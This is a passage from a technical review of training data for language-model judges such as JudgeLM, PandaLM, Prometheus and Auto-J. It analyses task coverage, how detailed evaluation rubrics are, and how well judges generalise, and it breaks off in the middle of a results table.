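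The 999 comparisons in PandaLM's test set are spread slightly more evenly, with an effective number of about 18.8 out of 21. Comparing the labels suggests problems that entropy alone does not show in either set.

| Labels | JudgeLM validation set | PandaLM test set |
|---|---|---|
| In both: writing, recommendation, planning, art, math, culture, coding, geography, finance, roleplay, others | 2,916 (58.3%) | 509 (51.0%) |
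| Only in JudgeLM: private matters, science, common sense, health, history, law, hardware, technique | 2,084 (41.7%) | 0 |
| Only in PandaLM: business, factual questions, summarizing, linguistics, emotion, entity processing, explaining, retrieval, documents, chat | 0 | 490 (49.0%) |

JudgeLM's coverage of PandaLM's test set is 51%. Zhu and colleagues report that the other 49% of the test samples are of kinds absent from JudgeLM. The effective number doesn't show this gap because it depends only on the sizes of the categories. If every science question in JudgeLM were replaced with a summarizing task, the effective number would still be 16.2, but coverage would rise by 6.4 points.

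### Is the gap really 49%?

A label that appears in only one dataset probably doesn't mean the other lacks that kind of task. The labels that appear only in JudgeLM are nearly all topics, such as history and health. Seven of the ten that appear only in PandaLM describe a form of task: answering a factual question, summarizing, processing entities, explaining, retrieving, working with a document, and chatting. "When did the French Revolution begin?" is a history question under one set of labels and a factual question under the other. The mismatch in the opposite direction is nearly as large, at 41.7%, as one would expect if two similar collections had been labeled by different criteria. Zhu and colleagues give the counts without explaining how they assigned the labels.

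The seven form labels cover 313 of the 490 supposedly unseen samples. The other three labels (business, linguistics and emotion) cover 177, or 17.7% of the test set. Even some of those samples may fit a JudgeLM label, since a business email could count as writing. Comparing label names is generally an unreliable way to find missing tasks. For example, Kim and colleagues' benchmark covers nine abilities, and only planning appears by name among JudgeLM's labels. Yet the benchmark tests mathematics under reasoning, and JudgeLM has 250 math questions.

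JudgeLM counts no summarization tasks among its 5,000 validation questions, yet one of its sources, Dolly-15K, includes them. If the validation questions are a random sample and the count is right, the 100,000 training questions would contain, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 60 summarization tasks. That is hard to believe unless Dolly contributed very little or the filtering removed its summarization tasks. More likely, these tasks were categorized by topic, so a request to summarize an article about the Roman Empire was counted as history.

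The PandaLM figures are also less reliable than 999 samples would suggest. The samples come from at most 252 instructions, each with up to ten pairs of answers, so the 64 summarizing samples could represent as few as seven instructions. The PandaLM team also discarded the comparisons on which its annotators disagreed, so the proportions partly reflect how easily people agree on each kind of task.

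These problems all make the 49% look too high, but shared labels can also hide gaps. Both sets contain coding, for example, but the counts don't show whether one has short Python functions and the other has spreadsheet formulas. A fairer comparison would label every question by topic and by type of task, and have the same people label both sets without knowing which set each question came from. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that JudgeLM's data has too few workplace tasks, and possibly too few tasks based on a supplied text, though how many are missing is unknown.

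### What was still missing in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence. The existing data they gathered had too little reasoning, too few right-or-wrong judgments, and no questions from the newer, harder datasets that developers had built for reinforcement learning. The last of these gaps has narrowed the most. Hard mathematics usually has an answer that a program can check, so they could collect up to 20 answers per question from 12 models and label them automatically. Of the 24 sources in their final mix, five are mathematical, six involve reasoning in ordinary language, and five are chat.

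These datasets include some code, but far less than tests like Arena-Hard, and little compared with the work that developers now give to models. Code makes up 4% of JudgeLM's validation questions and 5% of PandaLM's test. Four of Xu and colleagues' sources include code, and two of those concern finding or fixing problems in real software projects.

The tool-use data came from three sources, and much of it consists of single function calls. One source, When2Call, covers whether a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask a question or refuse. It comes from the same project as the test on which the 20-billion-parameter judge gained 15 points, so some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

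Judging one call is also much easier than judging a transcript in which an agent makes dozens of calls and an early mistake matters only later. Developers have started to collect such transcripts, at least for computer use, and used them to train the 2026 judge OSReward.

Long documents are missing from the early datasets, largely because of how they were built. Wang, Yu and colleagues cut every PandaLM input to 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, which had to hold the instruction, any supplied text and both answers. JudgeLM's limit was 2,048 tokens. In the data that GPT-3 generated from the 175 seed tasks, the supplied text averaged under 13 words. So when these datasets include summarizing tasks, the text to summarize is usually only a few sentences long. Tests can leave out long documents too. Raju and colleagues removed prompts of more than 5,000 words because they might overwhelm the judge.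 Xu and colleagues' dataset is much larger, but none of its six domains is long documents, so it's not clear that it fixes this.

JudgeLM's training data also leaves out multi-turn conversations. ShareGPT is full of them, but a JudgeLM record has room for only one question and two answers. Zhu and colleagues say their judge can extend to multi-turn chat, although it was not trained on that format. A judge trained only on single questions has had no training in spotting an answer that contradicts something the model said six turns earlier. Drawing more instructions from ShareGPT would not help unless the developer kept the earlier turns.

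Category counts probably overstate how well these datasets cover specialist fields. Law, health and finance together make up 12.5% of JudgeLM's validation questions. But "can my landlord keep my deposit?" and "which clause of this lease is unenforceable?" both count as law, and people who share their ChatGPT conversations probably ask the first kind more often. Xu and colleagues' six domains include neither medicine nor law. PandaLM's test has no category for either, and only 40 comparisons on finance. Raju and colleagues added all three fields to their test and found that they needed about 90 to 100 prompts per category before the results were steady enough to interpret, which is a useful minimum for anyone checking for a specialist gap.

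The JudgeLM comparison doesn't cover language, because neither set of labels records it. A dataset could be entirely in English and still have an effective number of 16.2. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were both English-only when Raju and colleagues examined them. Their own test added languages including Japanese, Arabic and Hungarian, and exposed a mistake that no English test could have caught. When a prompt asked for an answer in Hungarian, the judge, GPT-4o, chose a detailed answer in English over a short one in Hungarian. Raju and colleagues had to change the judge's instructions to penalise answers in the wrong language.

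Newer datasets have begun to fill this gap. Kim and colleagues had native speakers of ten languages, including Spanish and Kazakh, write tasks for their benchmark, and the POLLUX project built a test and judges for Russian. HelpSteer3, a 2025 collection of human preferences, covers several languages, but Xu and colleagues list it only as a source for code and reasoning. A developer who needs a judge for Thai or Bengali can now find some tasks to test it on, but will have more trouble finding enough to train it.

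## How detailed are the evaluation criteria in these datasets?

Zhu and colleagues criticized earlier judge data for its coarse criteria, but their own dataset for JudgeLM did little to fix the problem. It is one of only two without explicit criteria among the eleven datasets and benchmarks that Xie and colleagues compared.

An invented example shows why the level of detail in the criteria matters. A user writes, "Plan a morning walk in central Rome for my grandparents, who are in their eighties." Answer 1 is a neat timetable of eight sights with a sentence of history about each. Answer 2 is a plain paragraph that covers three sights close together and mentions where to sit down.

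| Level of detail | What the judge has to decide | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | Which answer is better? | Answer 1, because it looks more thorough |
| A few general qualities | Which is more complete? Which is more concise? | Answer 1 for completeness, answer 2 for conciseness |
| Criteria for the type of task | Is the plan clear, feasible, creative and thorough? | Depends on how the judge weighs thoroughness against feasibility |
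| A rubric chosen by the user | Would the reader learn some Roman history? (5 = something about every stop, 1 = nothing) | Answer 1 |
| Criteria for this instruction | Are there places to rest? Does the route avoid steps? Is the distance manageable at eighty? | Answer 2 |

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. A good judge might work this out alone, but written criteria make it easier.

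### From one preference to a separate list for every question

In most early datasets, judges give an overall preference. According to *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), the judge's instructions in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that used models to simulate human feedback, were to choose "based on your judgment and based on your own preference".

UltraFeedback's criteria are more specific. GPT-4 scored its answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. But developers who reuse the data often discard this detail. For each instruction, for example, *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Presumably this is why *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) lists UltraFeedback among the popular pairwise datasets that have no criterion.

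FLASK, a 2023 test of language models, uses 12 "skills". Three concern logic (robustness, correctness and efficiency) and two concern background knowledge (factuality and common sense). Four concern how a model handles the problem: comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition, which is roughly whether the model recognises its own limits. The last three, conciseness, readability and harmlessness, concern the user. These distinctions are useful, but "completeness" doesn't specify what a complete answer to a particular question would contain.

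*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun et al., 2024), which introduces Auto-J, describes 332 criteria written by hand and assigned to 58 scenarios, such as writing an email or solving a math problem. Some criteria, such as accuracy, apply to many scenarios, including planning. The planning scenario also has its own criteria, under which a plan should have clear objectives and a timeline, propose realistic steps, show some creativity and cover all the essentials. Other criteria cover structure and layout. The planning criteria would help with the walk in Rome, since "realistic steps" could remind a judge to think about who is walking. But the same criteria also apply to a product launch, so they are too general to include a detail like benches.

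The Feedback Collection, the training data for Prometheus, lets the user choose the rubric. It contains about 1,000 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded from 50 that the researchers wrote. Each has a five-point scale, and the criteria can be specific, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss. *Prometheus 2* shows why a user might want to choose the rubric. One answer explains software containers by comparing them to putting things in a box, and another describes them in terms of libraries and dependencies. The second is better if the criterion is correct use of industry terms, but the first does well when judged on whether a beginner could follow it.

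Praetor (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter judge for Chinese and English, goes further by using criteria written for each question. A language model wrote the criteria under a general guideline that puts following the instruction and getting the facts right before style. Another model scored them for relevance, and weak ones were rewritten. The resulting dataset has about 947,000 judging examples across 9 task types and 68 subtypes.

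Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 break the criteria for a single instruction into a list of yes-or-no checks. Their developers usually call the whole list a rubric. The main differences are in who writes the list and what the writer gets to see:

- *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced collections for medicine and science with 7 to 20 checks per question. Models wrote them from a reference answer and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
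- OpenRubrics shows a model both a preferred and a rejected answer, and asks what distinguishes them. The model separates hard rules, which the user stated, from principles, which the user left unstated. Liu and colleagues keep a list only if a model using it picks the preferred answer.
- *RubricHub* (2026) has about 110,000 questions, with more than 30 checks on average for those in writing and medicine.
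- PointRubric, which Xie and colleagues adapted from OpenRubrics, has only 1,042 questions with six checks each. But it has four answers to every question and records whether each answer passes each check, for a total of 25,008 labels.

In one example from OpenRubrics, the instruction is to describe a character vividly in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer is a single paragraph, while the other exceeds the limit and turns into what looks like a quiz. Two judges trained without lists of criteria preferred the second answer because it had more detail. Liu and colleagues' judge used a list of eight criteria, including three hard rules, and rejected the second answer for breaking the paragraph limit.

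These datasets add many new criteria but far fewer new tasks. OpenRubrics takes prompts from UltraFeedback and other existing collections, and RubricHub's chat questions come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### How a judge can learn to ignore its criterion

Suppose that every record in a training set tells the judge to pick the more helpful answer. If c is that criterion, then across the whole training set

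P(V | Q, R₁, R₂, c) = P(V | Q, R₁, R₂)

Knowing the criterion doesn't help predict the verdict. A model that ignores the criterion can fit the data just as well as one that uses it, so training doesn't encourage the model to use it. When a user later replaces "helpful" with "suitable for a child", the judge may still choose the answer it would have called helpful.

Varying the criteria helps, but may not be enough to make a judge rely on them. The Feedback Collection pairs each rubric with 20 instructions but each instruction with only one rubric. GPT-4 wrote the instructions to suit the rubrics, so a judge can often guess what matters from the instruction alone. To make the criterion necessary, a dataset would have to repeat the same instruction and pair of answers with different criteria and different verdicts, as in the example about software containers.

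A long list of criteria with a single verdict has a similar weakness. If a record lists eight criteria but only marks answer A as the winner, the judge may learn to pick A without checking all eight. PointRubric avoids this by labelling each criterion separately.

Detailed criteria could also lead a judge to rely on the criterion and neglect the answer. Models nearly always meet some criteria and nearly always fail others, so a judge can partly predict the verdict from the wording alone. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers on the text of criteria, mostly medical ones, without showing them any answers. The classifiers predicted a judge's yes-or-no verdicts better than chance. A developer can reduce this risk by pairing every criterion with some answers that pass and some that fail. PointRubric's four answers to each question include one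 written to score well and one written to score badly.

Auto-J shows that it can be hard to train a judge to use criteria. Li and colleagues first included the scenario's criteria in the training input, but the resulting models often just paraphrased them. The researchers then removed the criteria from the input and kept the judgments that GPT-4 had written with access to them. A judge trained this way can learn typical standards for each scenario, but it gets no practice applying a criterion that a user supplies.

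Huang and colleagues tested whether Auto-J and Prometheus respond to a request to judge one particular quality. Adapting the prompt to that quality lowered Prometheus's score from 48.9% to 47.9% on factual accuracy and from 81.2% to 77.1% on toxicity. Auto-J's results were mostly flat too, and Huang and colleagues concluded that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions. That conclusion seems too strong for Auto-J, whose accuracy on a safety test rose from 71.8% to 86.9% with the adapted prompt. The result for Prometheus is more troubling because its training included 1,000 different rubrics.

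Specialised training may not be the only cause. Bagaria and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, to judge medical answers against a criterion, then reversed the criterion and asked again. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Part of the problem is that the judge was weak, since it also often missed changes in the answers. When the researchers kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer that violated it with one that met it, the verdict flipped in only 37.7% of cases. Another model wrote the reversed criteria and the contrasting answers, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them.

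Stronger models may have the problem too. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had frontier models grade university-level proofs with two rubrics, one of which penalised methods too advanced for the course. The average scores barely changed. One judge gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs 0.93 with the ordinary rubric and 0.91 with the stricter one. The paper attributes this to the judges' prior ideas of what a good proof is, but the averages would also have barely changed if few of the proofs used advanced methods.

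Some evidence suggests that specialised training makes judges worse at adapting to custom criteria. Biskupski and Kleber found that a general chat model adapted better than specialised judges of similar size. But several of the judges they tested were safety filters, built to detect a fixed list of harms, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to judges like Prometheus.

### Twelve rubrics against a thousand

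The best-known test of detailed criteria is in the original *Prometheus* paper. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 13B separately on two datasets. One used FLASK's 12 skills as rubrics, and the other was the Feedback Collection, which has about 1,000 rubrics. They then measured the correlation between each judge's scores and GPT-4's, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

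| Test | Untrained base model | 12 coarse rubrics | About 1,000 fine rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, rubrics from the Feedback Collection | 0.441 | 0.482 | 0.861 |
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.860 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| MT Bench | −0.020 | 0.417 | 0.473 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.517 | 0.467 |

The second row looks decisive because, on rubrics neither judge had seen, training on coarse criteria barely raised the base model's score, while training on detailed criteria nearly doubled it. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that training on a wide range of rubrics is important for handling custom ones.

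But Kim and colleagues made Feedback Bench by the same procedure as the Feedback Collection. GPT-4 received a target score, such as 3, and wrote an answer to earn it. The benchmark's "GPT-4 scores" are these targets, not grades that GPT-4 gave after reading the answers. Prometheus had trained on 100,000 answers made this way, so it had plenty of practice at recognising what GPT-4 writes when aiming for a 3. When GPT-4 graded the answers written for the new rubrics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.743 with the targets. Prometheus almost certainly wasn't a better judge than GPT-4 in general, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on such similar data made it natural for Prometheus to do better on this benchmark.

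On FLASK, by contrast, the coarse judge did better. It had trained on other FLASK examples, which use the same 12 skills. Kim and colleagues conclude that training directly on data like the test may be the best way to get a judge for one specific task. This is a reason for a developer who applies the same dozen criteria every day not to collect a thousand different ones.

Vicuna Bench and MT Bench are fairer tests because neither judge had trained on them. The fine judge scored higher on both, by 0.159 on Vicuna Bench and 0.056 on MT Bench. Each test has only 80 prompts, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. MT Bench results also vary a lot between models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus scored 0.293, well below the coarse judge. The Vicuna Bench result is better evidence, though it comes from a single test.

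A second set of results favours the fine judge more clearly. Kim and colleagues checked how often each judge gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the base model agreed with people 73.8% of the time, the coarse judge 67.4% and the fine judge 79.2%. On human judgments of MT Bench answers, the figures were 52.3%, 46.9% and 57.7%. So after training on the coarse data, the model agreed with people less often than the base model on both tests. But these tests measure broad human preferences, so they can't show whether the fine judge was better at following an unusual rubric.

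Even a clear win would not prove that the rubrics were responsible, because the two training sets differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues couldn't replace the rubrics in the Feedback Collection with coarse ones, since its instructions fitted the original rubrics too closely. They used FLASK's data instead, which gave the coarse judge 30,000 examples based on about 1,500 instructions from existing datasets. The fine judge had 100,000 examples based on 20,000 new instructions. FLASK's answers came from 15 models, while GPT-4 wrote all the answers in the Feedback Collection. Having more examples or more instructions could by itself account for much of the fine judge's advantage.

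### Two comparisons that change less

Kim and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus without any rubrics. Its correlation fell only slightly on the familiar rubrics, from 0.860 to 0.837, but fell further on the new ones, from 0.847 to 0.745, and on Vicuna Bench, from 0.457 to 0.355. This is perhaps because a judge can infer familiar rubrics from the instructions but needs to read unfamiliar ones. Removing the reference answers lowered the correlation on the new rubrics even more, to 0.626. Reference answers therefore seem to explain more of Prometheus's success on Feedback Bench than rubrics do, although the two mattered about equally on Vicuna Bench. This experiment compares rubrics with no rubrics, so it doesn't show whether 1,000 rubrics are better than 12.

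Praetor comes closest to isolating the effect of detail. Leng and colleagues kept the training data the same but replaced the criteria for each question with one shared set for each type of task. The average correlation across their tests fell from 0.76 to 0.73, and the share of pairwise verdicts that were correct in both orders fell from 65.7% to 63.4%. This suggests that criteria for individual questions help, but not by much. Leaving out general instruction data, which helps the judge keep its ability to follow instructions, had about the same effect (0.72 and 63.5%). Using an equal amount of unfiltered data lowered the correlation more, to 0.70.

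Praetor's small gain is probably a better guide to how much detailed criteria help than the jump from 0.454 to 0.860. It may still understate the benefit for users with unusual requirements, because several of Leng and colleagues' tests give the judge no criteria to follow.

### When detailed criteria make judging worse

All of this assumes that the criteria are good, and RubricBench provides the strongest evidence that they often aren't. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers and wrote criteria for each instruction without looking at the answers. They then had seven models judge the pairs with no criteria, with criteria the models wrote themselves, and with the human-written criteria.

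With no criteria, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the answer people preferred in 38.8% of pairs. This rose to 57.8% with criteria it wrote itself and 84.9% with criteria written by people. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 51.5%, 54.6% and 82.9%. The gap between a model's own criteria and human-written ones was 22 to 28 points for all seven models, and writing more lists or revising them repeatedly didn't close it. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and in many the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary data. Still, nearly all the large datasets of detailed criteria rely on models to write them.

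The model-written lists included many unnecessary rules and missed important ones. Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of the rules had no match in the human list. Some of those may have been reasonable extras, but others reversed the verdict. One user asked for code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human criteria required the answer to say so and handle a stated subset of cases. The model's criteria required specific programming libraries the user hadn't asked for, and so rewarded an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's criteria checked the arithmetic of an answer that had assumed 3%.

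On RubricBench, each model did at least slightly better with its own criteria than with none. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated criteria cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. A list of desirable features may distract a judge when one answer is simply correct, as on JudgeBench.

Detailed criteria are sometimes redundant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) measured how closely model judges agreed when grading answers to questions with an official solution. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. For questions like these, a developer might do better to spend money on checking reference answers than on writing detailed rubrics. That option isn't available for open-ended tasks, such as planning a morning in Rome, because they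 have no official answer.

Criteria can also overlap, so that the total score counts the same quality several times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that this distorts the combined result. Suppose the checklist for the walk has four items: a start time, a time for each stop, a finish time and somewhere to rest. With equal weights, answer 1 scores 3 out of 4 and answer 2 scores 1 out of 4. Each item is reasonable, but together they favour a walk that the grandparents couldn't finish.

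Narrow criteria can penalise a good answer for taking an unexpected approach. Li and colleagues encountered this problem while building Auto-J. When GPT-4 graded single answers using the scenario criteria, it followed them too closely. Without the criteria, it wrote shorter critiques that sometimes picked up details the criteria had missed. They therefore had GPT-4 write one critique of each kind and combine the two. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tested what happened when faults were added to sound lists of criteria. Criteria that were too rigid, that measured the wrong thing or that an answer could satisfy with a trick lowered the lists' quality scores the most.

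Even with correct criteria, judges make mistakes. In RubricBench, they chose the wrong answer at least 15% of the time with the human lists, sometimes after noting that the answer failed an essential requirement. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four software patches that all made the same effective change to a setting and nothing else. The judge scored three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

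A judge has more chances to make a mistake on a longer list. If it decides each item correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every item on a 30-item list right for only about one answer in five. Many of those errors will cancel out in a total score, but they matter more when one item should decide the outcome, such as whether the request should have been refused. In that case, a short list with the essential requirement clearly marked is probably safer.

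## Do judges trained on narrow data judge worse?

Training data can be narrow because it has too few examples, too few questions of a given kind, or too few kinds of task. Suppose a developer trains a judge on 3,000 algebra problems. Training it on 100,000 would probably make it better at judging algebra, though it might still do worse on algebra problems it has never seen than on those in its training data. Neither result would show whether it can judge a letter of condolence, because that kind of task is missing from its training data. New seed tasks are meant to fill this gap, but much of the published evidence is about adding examples of a familiar task or testing judges on new questions within it.

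### Does more data of the same mix help?

More data of the same mix helps, though with diminishing returns. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM models of three sizes on four amounts of data and measured how often the models' verdicts matched GPT-4's.

| Training examples | 7B judge | 13B judge | 33B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.87% | 80.61% | 85.38% |
| 10,000 | 78.89% | 83.19% | 87.49% |
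| 30,000 | 81.43% | 84.39% | 88.84% |
| 100,000 | 83.71% | 85.87% | 90.06% |

Increasing the training data from 3,500 to 100,000 examples removed about a third of the disagreements with GPT-4 for both the 7B and 33B judges. Each doubling of the data raised agreement by about 1.6 points for the 7B judge and 1 point for the 33B judge. Using a bigger model helped more, as the 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples beat the 7B judge trained on 100,000.

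Reference answers also helped the 7B judge, more than tripling the data without references did. With 3,500 examples, it reached 80.15% when it had a reference answer in both training and testing. The comparison is slightly inexact because GPT-4 also saw the references when it produced the verdicts for that test.

The test questions came from the same pool as the training questions and fall into the same 19 categories. The table therefore shows how well a judge learns to predict GPT-4's judgments on one mix of tasks.

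### Do judges cope with new questions of a familiar kind?

Singh and colleagues ran the most careful test of this. They used questions with known answers from two datasets, DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, business and psychology. For each question they collected a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't pick the right one by recognising a model's style. They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both. They also trained separate judges on answers from weaker models and on answers from stronger ones.

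They then tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training data and on answers to questions it had never seen. A verdict counted only if it was right with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on unseen questions than on seen ones. The changes ranged from +0.6 to −10.2 points, and the best judge had the largest drop. The table gives results for the combined training method, with answers from stronger models.

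| Base model | Untrained, unseen questions | Trained, seen questions | Trained, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.76% | 65.15% | 59.27% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.14% | 67.30% | 60.86% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.03% | 81.31% | 71.14% |

The table shows that most of the improvement from training carried over to new questions. Mistral-24B gained about 44 points on seen questions and 33 on unseen ones, so it kept roughly three quarters of its improvement. The two smaller models kept more than 80%. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges struggle to generalise to new questions, which describes the drop fairly but not how much carried over.

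Ministral-8B with supervised fine-tuning alone was the only judge that did slightly better on unseen questions, but it had also learned much less than the others, reaching only about 44% accuracy on either set. A small drop can therefore mean that a judge learned little to begin with, so a developer should look at accuracy on unseen questions before considering the gap.

Memory probably explains part of the gap. The answers in the seen-question test were new, but each maths problem still has the same solution, so a judge that remembers it from training can look for it. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gap, though. Singh and colleagues trained for three passes over the DeepScaleR data and ten over the MMLU-Pro data, yet the drops on MMLU-Pro were smaller, ranging from 1.2 to 4.5 points across the two base models tested, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

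In both datasets, the unseen questions came from the same distribution as the training questions. The study therefore measures how much judges depend on particular questions, but not how much worse they judge types of task missing from their training data. Training a judge on 13 of MMLU-Pro's 14 fields and testing it on the other would come closer to measuring that, but Singh and colleagues split the data by question.

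Their results also suggest that data can be narrow in which models wrote the answers. Judges trained on stronger models' answers beat those trained on weaker models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points when judging stronger models' answers to unseen DeepScaleR questions. PandaLM and JudgeLM were trained on answers that models wrote in 2023, so those answers would be out of date even if the instructions covered every task.

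### What happens when judges swap tests?

Huang and colleagues ran four published judges on one another's tests. In three of the tests, the judge chooses between two answers.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.3% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.6% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58% | 29.03% | 16.2% |
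| GPT-3.5 | 72.57% | 64.36% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% |

GPT-4 came first on all three tests. In the fourth, Prometheus's own, the judge scores a single answer. Prometheus beat GPT-4 on this test, as it had in its developers' experiments. On new rubrics, JudgeLM's and PandaLM's scores correlated below 0.39 with the intended scores. Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge is no general substitute for GPT-4, and for these four judges that is clearly right. It is harder to say how much of their weakness comes from tasks missing from their training data.

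The strongest apparent evidence that narrow data makes judges worse is PandaLM, which learned only from Alpaca's instructions and scored 16 points below JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test. But most of that gap could come from GPT-3.5, which supplied the verdicts PandaLM was trained on. GPT-3.5 scored only 72.57% on the same test, so even a perfect copy of it would have been 10 points behind JudgeLM.

In the other direction, JudgeLM-7B came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, even though Zhu and colleagues count 49% of that test as kinds of task absent from JudgeLM's data. Either judges transfer well to new kinds of task, or, as the category labels suggest, many of those tasks weren't really new. The overall score doesn't show which, but an easy way to find out would be to compare JudgeLM's accuracy on the 490 supposedly unfamiliar comparisons with its accuracy on the other 509.

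Zhu and colleagues' results by category weakly suggest that judging skill transfers between tasks. JudgeLM-33B agreed with GPT-4 on 87.33% of writing questions, which make up 12.5% of the validation set, and on 88.00% of roleplay questions, which make up 1.5%. If the training data has similar proportions, the judge did equally well on roleplay with about an eighth as many examples. But there were only 77 roleplay questions, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The judge also trained on some roleplay examples, and the result might be different for a task with none.

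In Huang and colleagues' study, the strongest sign that a judge's training data lacked a task comes from SALAD-Bench, a safety test. Judges choose between two answers, a format that PandaLM and JudgeLM were both trained on. JudgeLM chose correctly 82.45% of the time and PandaLM 57.03%. PandaLM's teacher, GPT-3.5, scored 95.54%, so the teacher can't explain PandaLM's low score. PandaLM's data probably contains few harmful requests, and therefore few examples of judging responses to them. The base model is another possible cause. PandaLM started from LLaMA, which had no training as an assistant, while JudgeLM started from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations and may have picked up some idea of what a safe reply looks like.

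Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on LLMBar, which pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that doesn't. In the adversarial parts, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction looks better. On those parts, all four judges picked the wrong answer more than half the time, while GPT-4 was right between 64% and 77% of the time. New instructions alone wouldn't fix this. When developers pair random answers from 2023 models, the better-written answer is probably also the more correct one in most cases, so a judge can learn to rely on how well an answer is written. The training data also needs pairs in which the better-written answer is the less correct one.

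### How much is due to format or the base model?

Prometheus's results in the table are worse than guessing, and the prompt format explains much of that. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose from 24.58% to 54.24% on JudgeLM's test and from 16.2% to 47.8% on Auto-J's. The questions and answers were the same, so unfamiliar tasks did not cause this difference of about 30 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from ties, since a five-point scale will often give two answers the same score.

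Smaller changes in format, such as adding reference answers, also matter. A 7B JudgeLM model trained without reference answers but tested with them scored 7 points lower than one trained with them.

The training method affects how well judges handle a new format. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges trained only to answer yes or no about single images. They had to choose between two images using criteria from their training, such as whether an image matches its description and whether it is safe. The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning struggled, while the one trained by reinforcement learning adapted, with a macro-F1 of 60.59% for matching and 82.23% for safety. A developer who saw only the supervised judge's results might have blamed missing training tasks and collected the wrong data.

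Even for untrained judges, how the question is asked can matter more than the training data. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, Laddha and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model judged 71.43% of answers correctly when it had to reply at once and 94.55% when it could reason first. On mathematics, however, quick verdicts were better for 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways.

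The base model has a smaller effect, but it is still large enough to confuse comparisons. Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna with LLaMA2-chat as the base for their 7B judge, and agreement rose from 81.11% to 83.87%. Huang and colleagues trained Vicuna on PandaLM's data and scored 72.37% on PandaLM's test, compared with 68.97% for the released PandaLM judge. That 3.4-point gain is four times the gap between JudgeLM and PandaLM on this test.

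Huang and colleagues trained Vicuna on each of the four datasets, so the base model can't explain differences between the resulting judges. But they report each judge's results only on the test that goes with its own training data. Testing each judge on the others' tests, as they did for the released judges, would have shown much more clearly what judges learn from each dataset.

They ran this experiment for a different reason. They also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs a label and can't write text, and it scored 81.30% on JudgeLM's test, a point below JudgeLM-7B. They argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier fitted to one dataset. The result shows that a high score on a judge's own test is poor evidence of general skill. The larger judge may still have other skills, because a test that a small classifier can pass wouldn't reveal them.

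### What happens when developers add or remove tasks?

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to choose between two answers, adding one kind of data at a time. This is the best evidence on missing tasks, because the base model, format and training method stayed the same.

| Training data | Judging correctness | Judging human preferences |
|---|---|---|
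| None | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Maths | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Maths and general knowledge | 63.1% | 59.8% |
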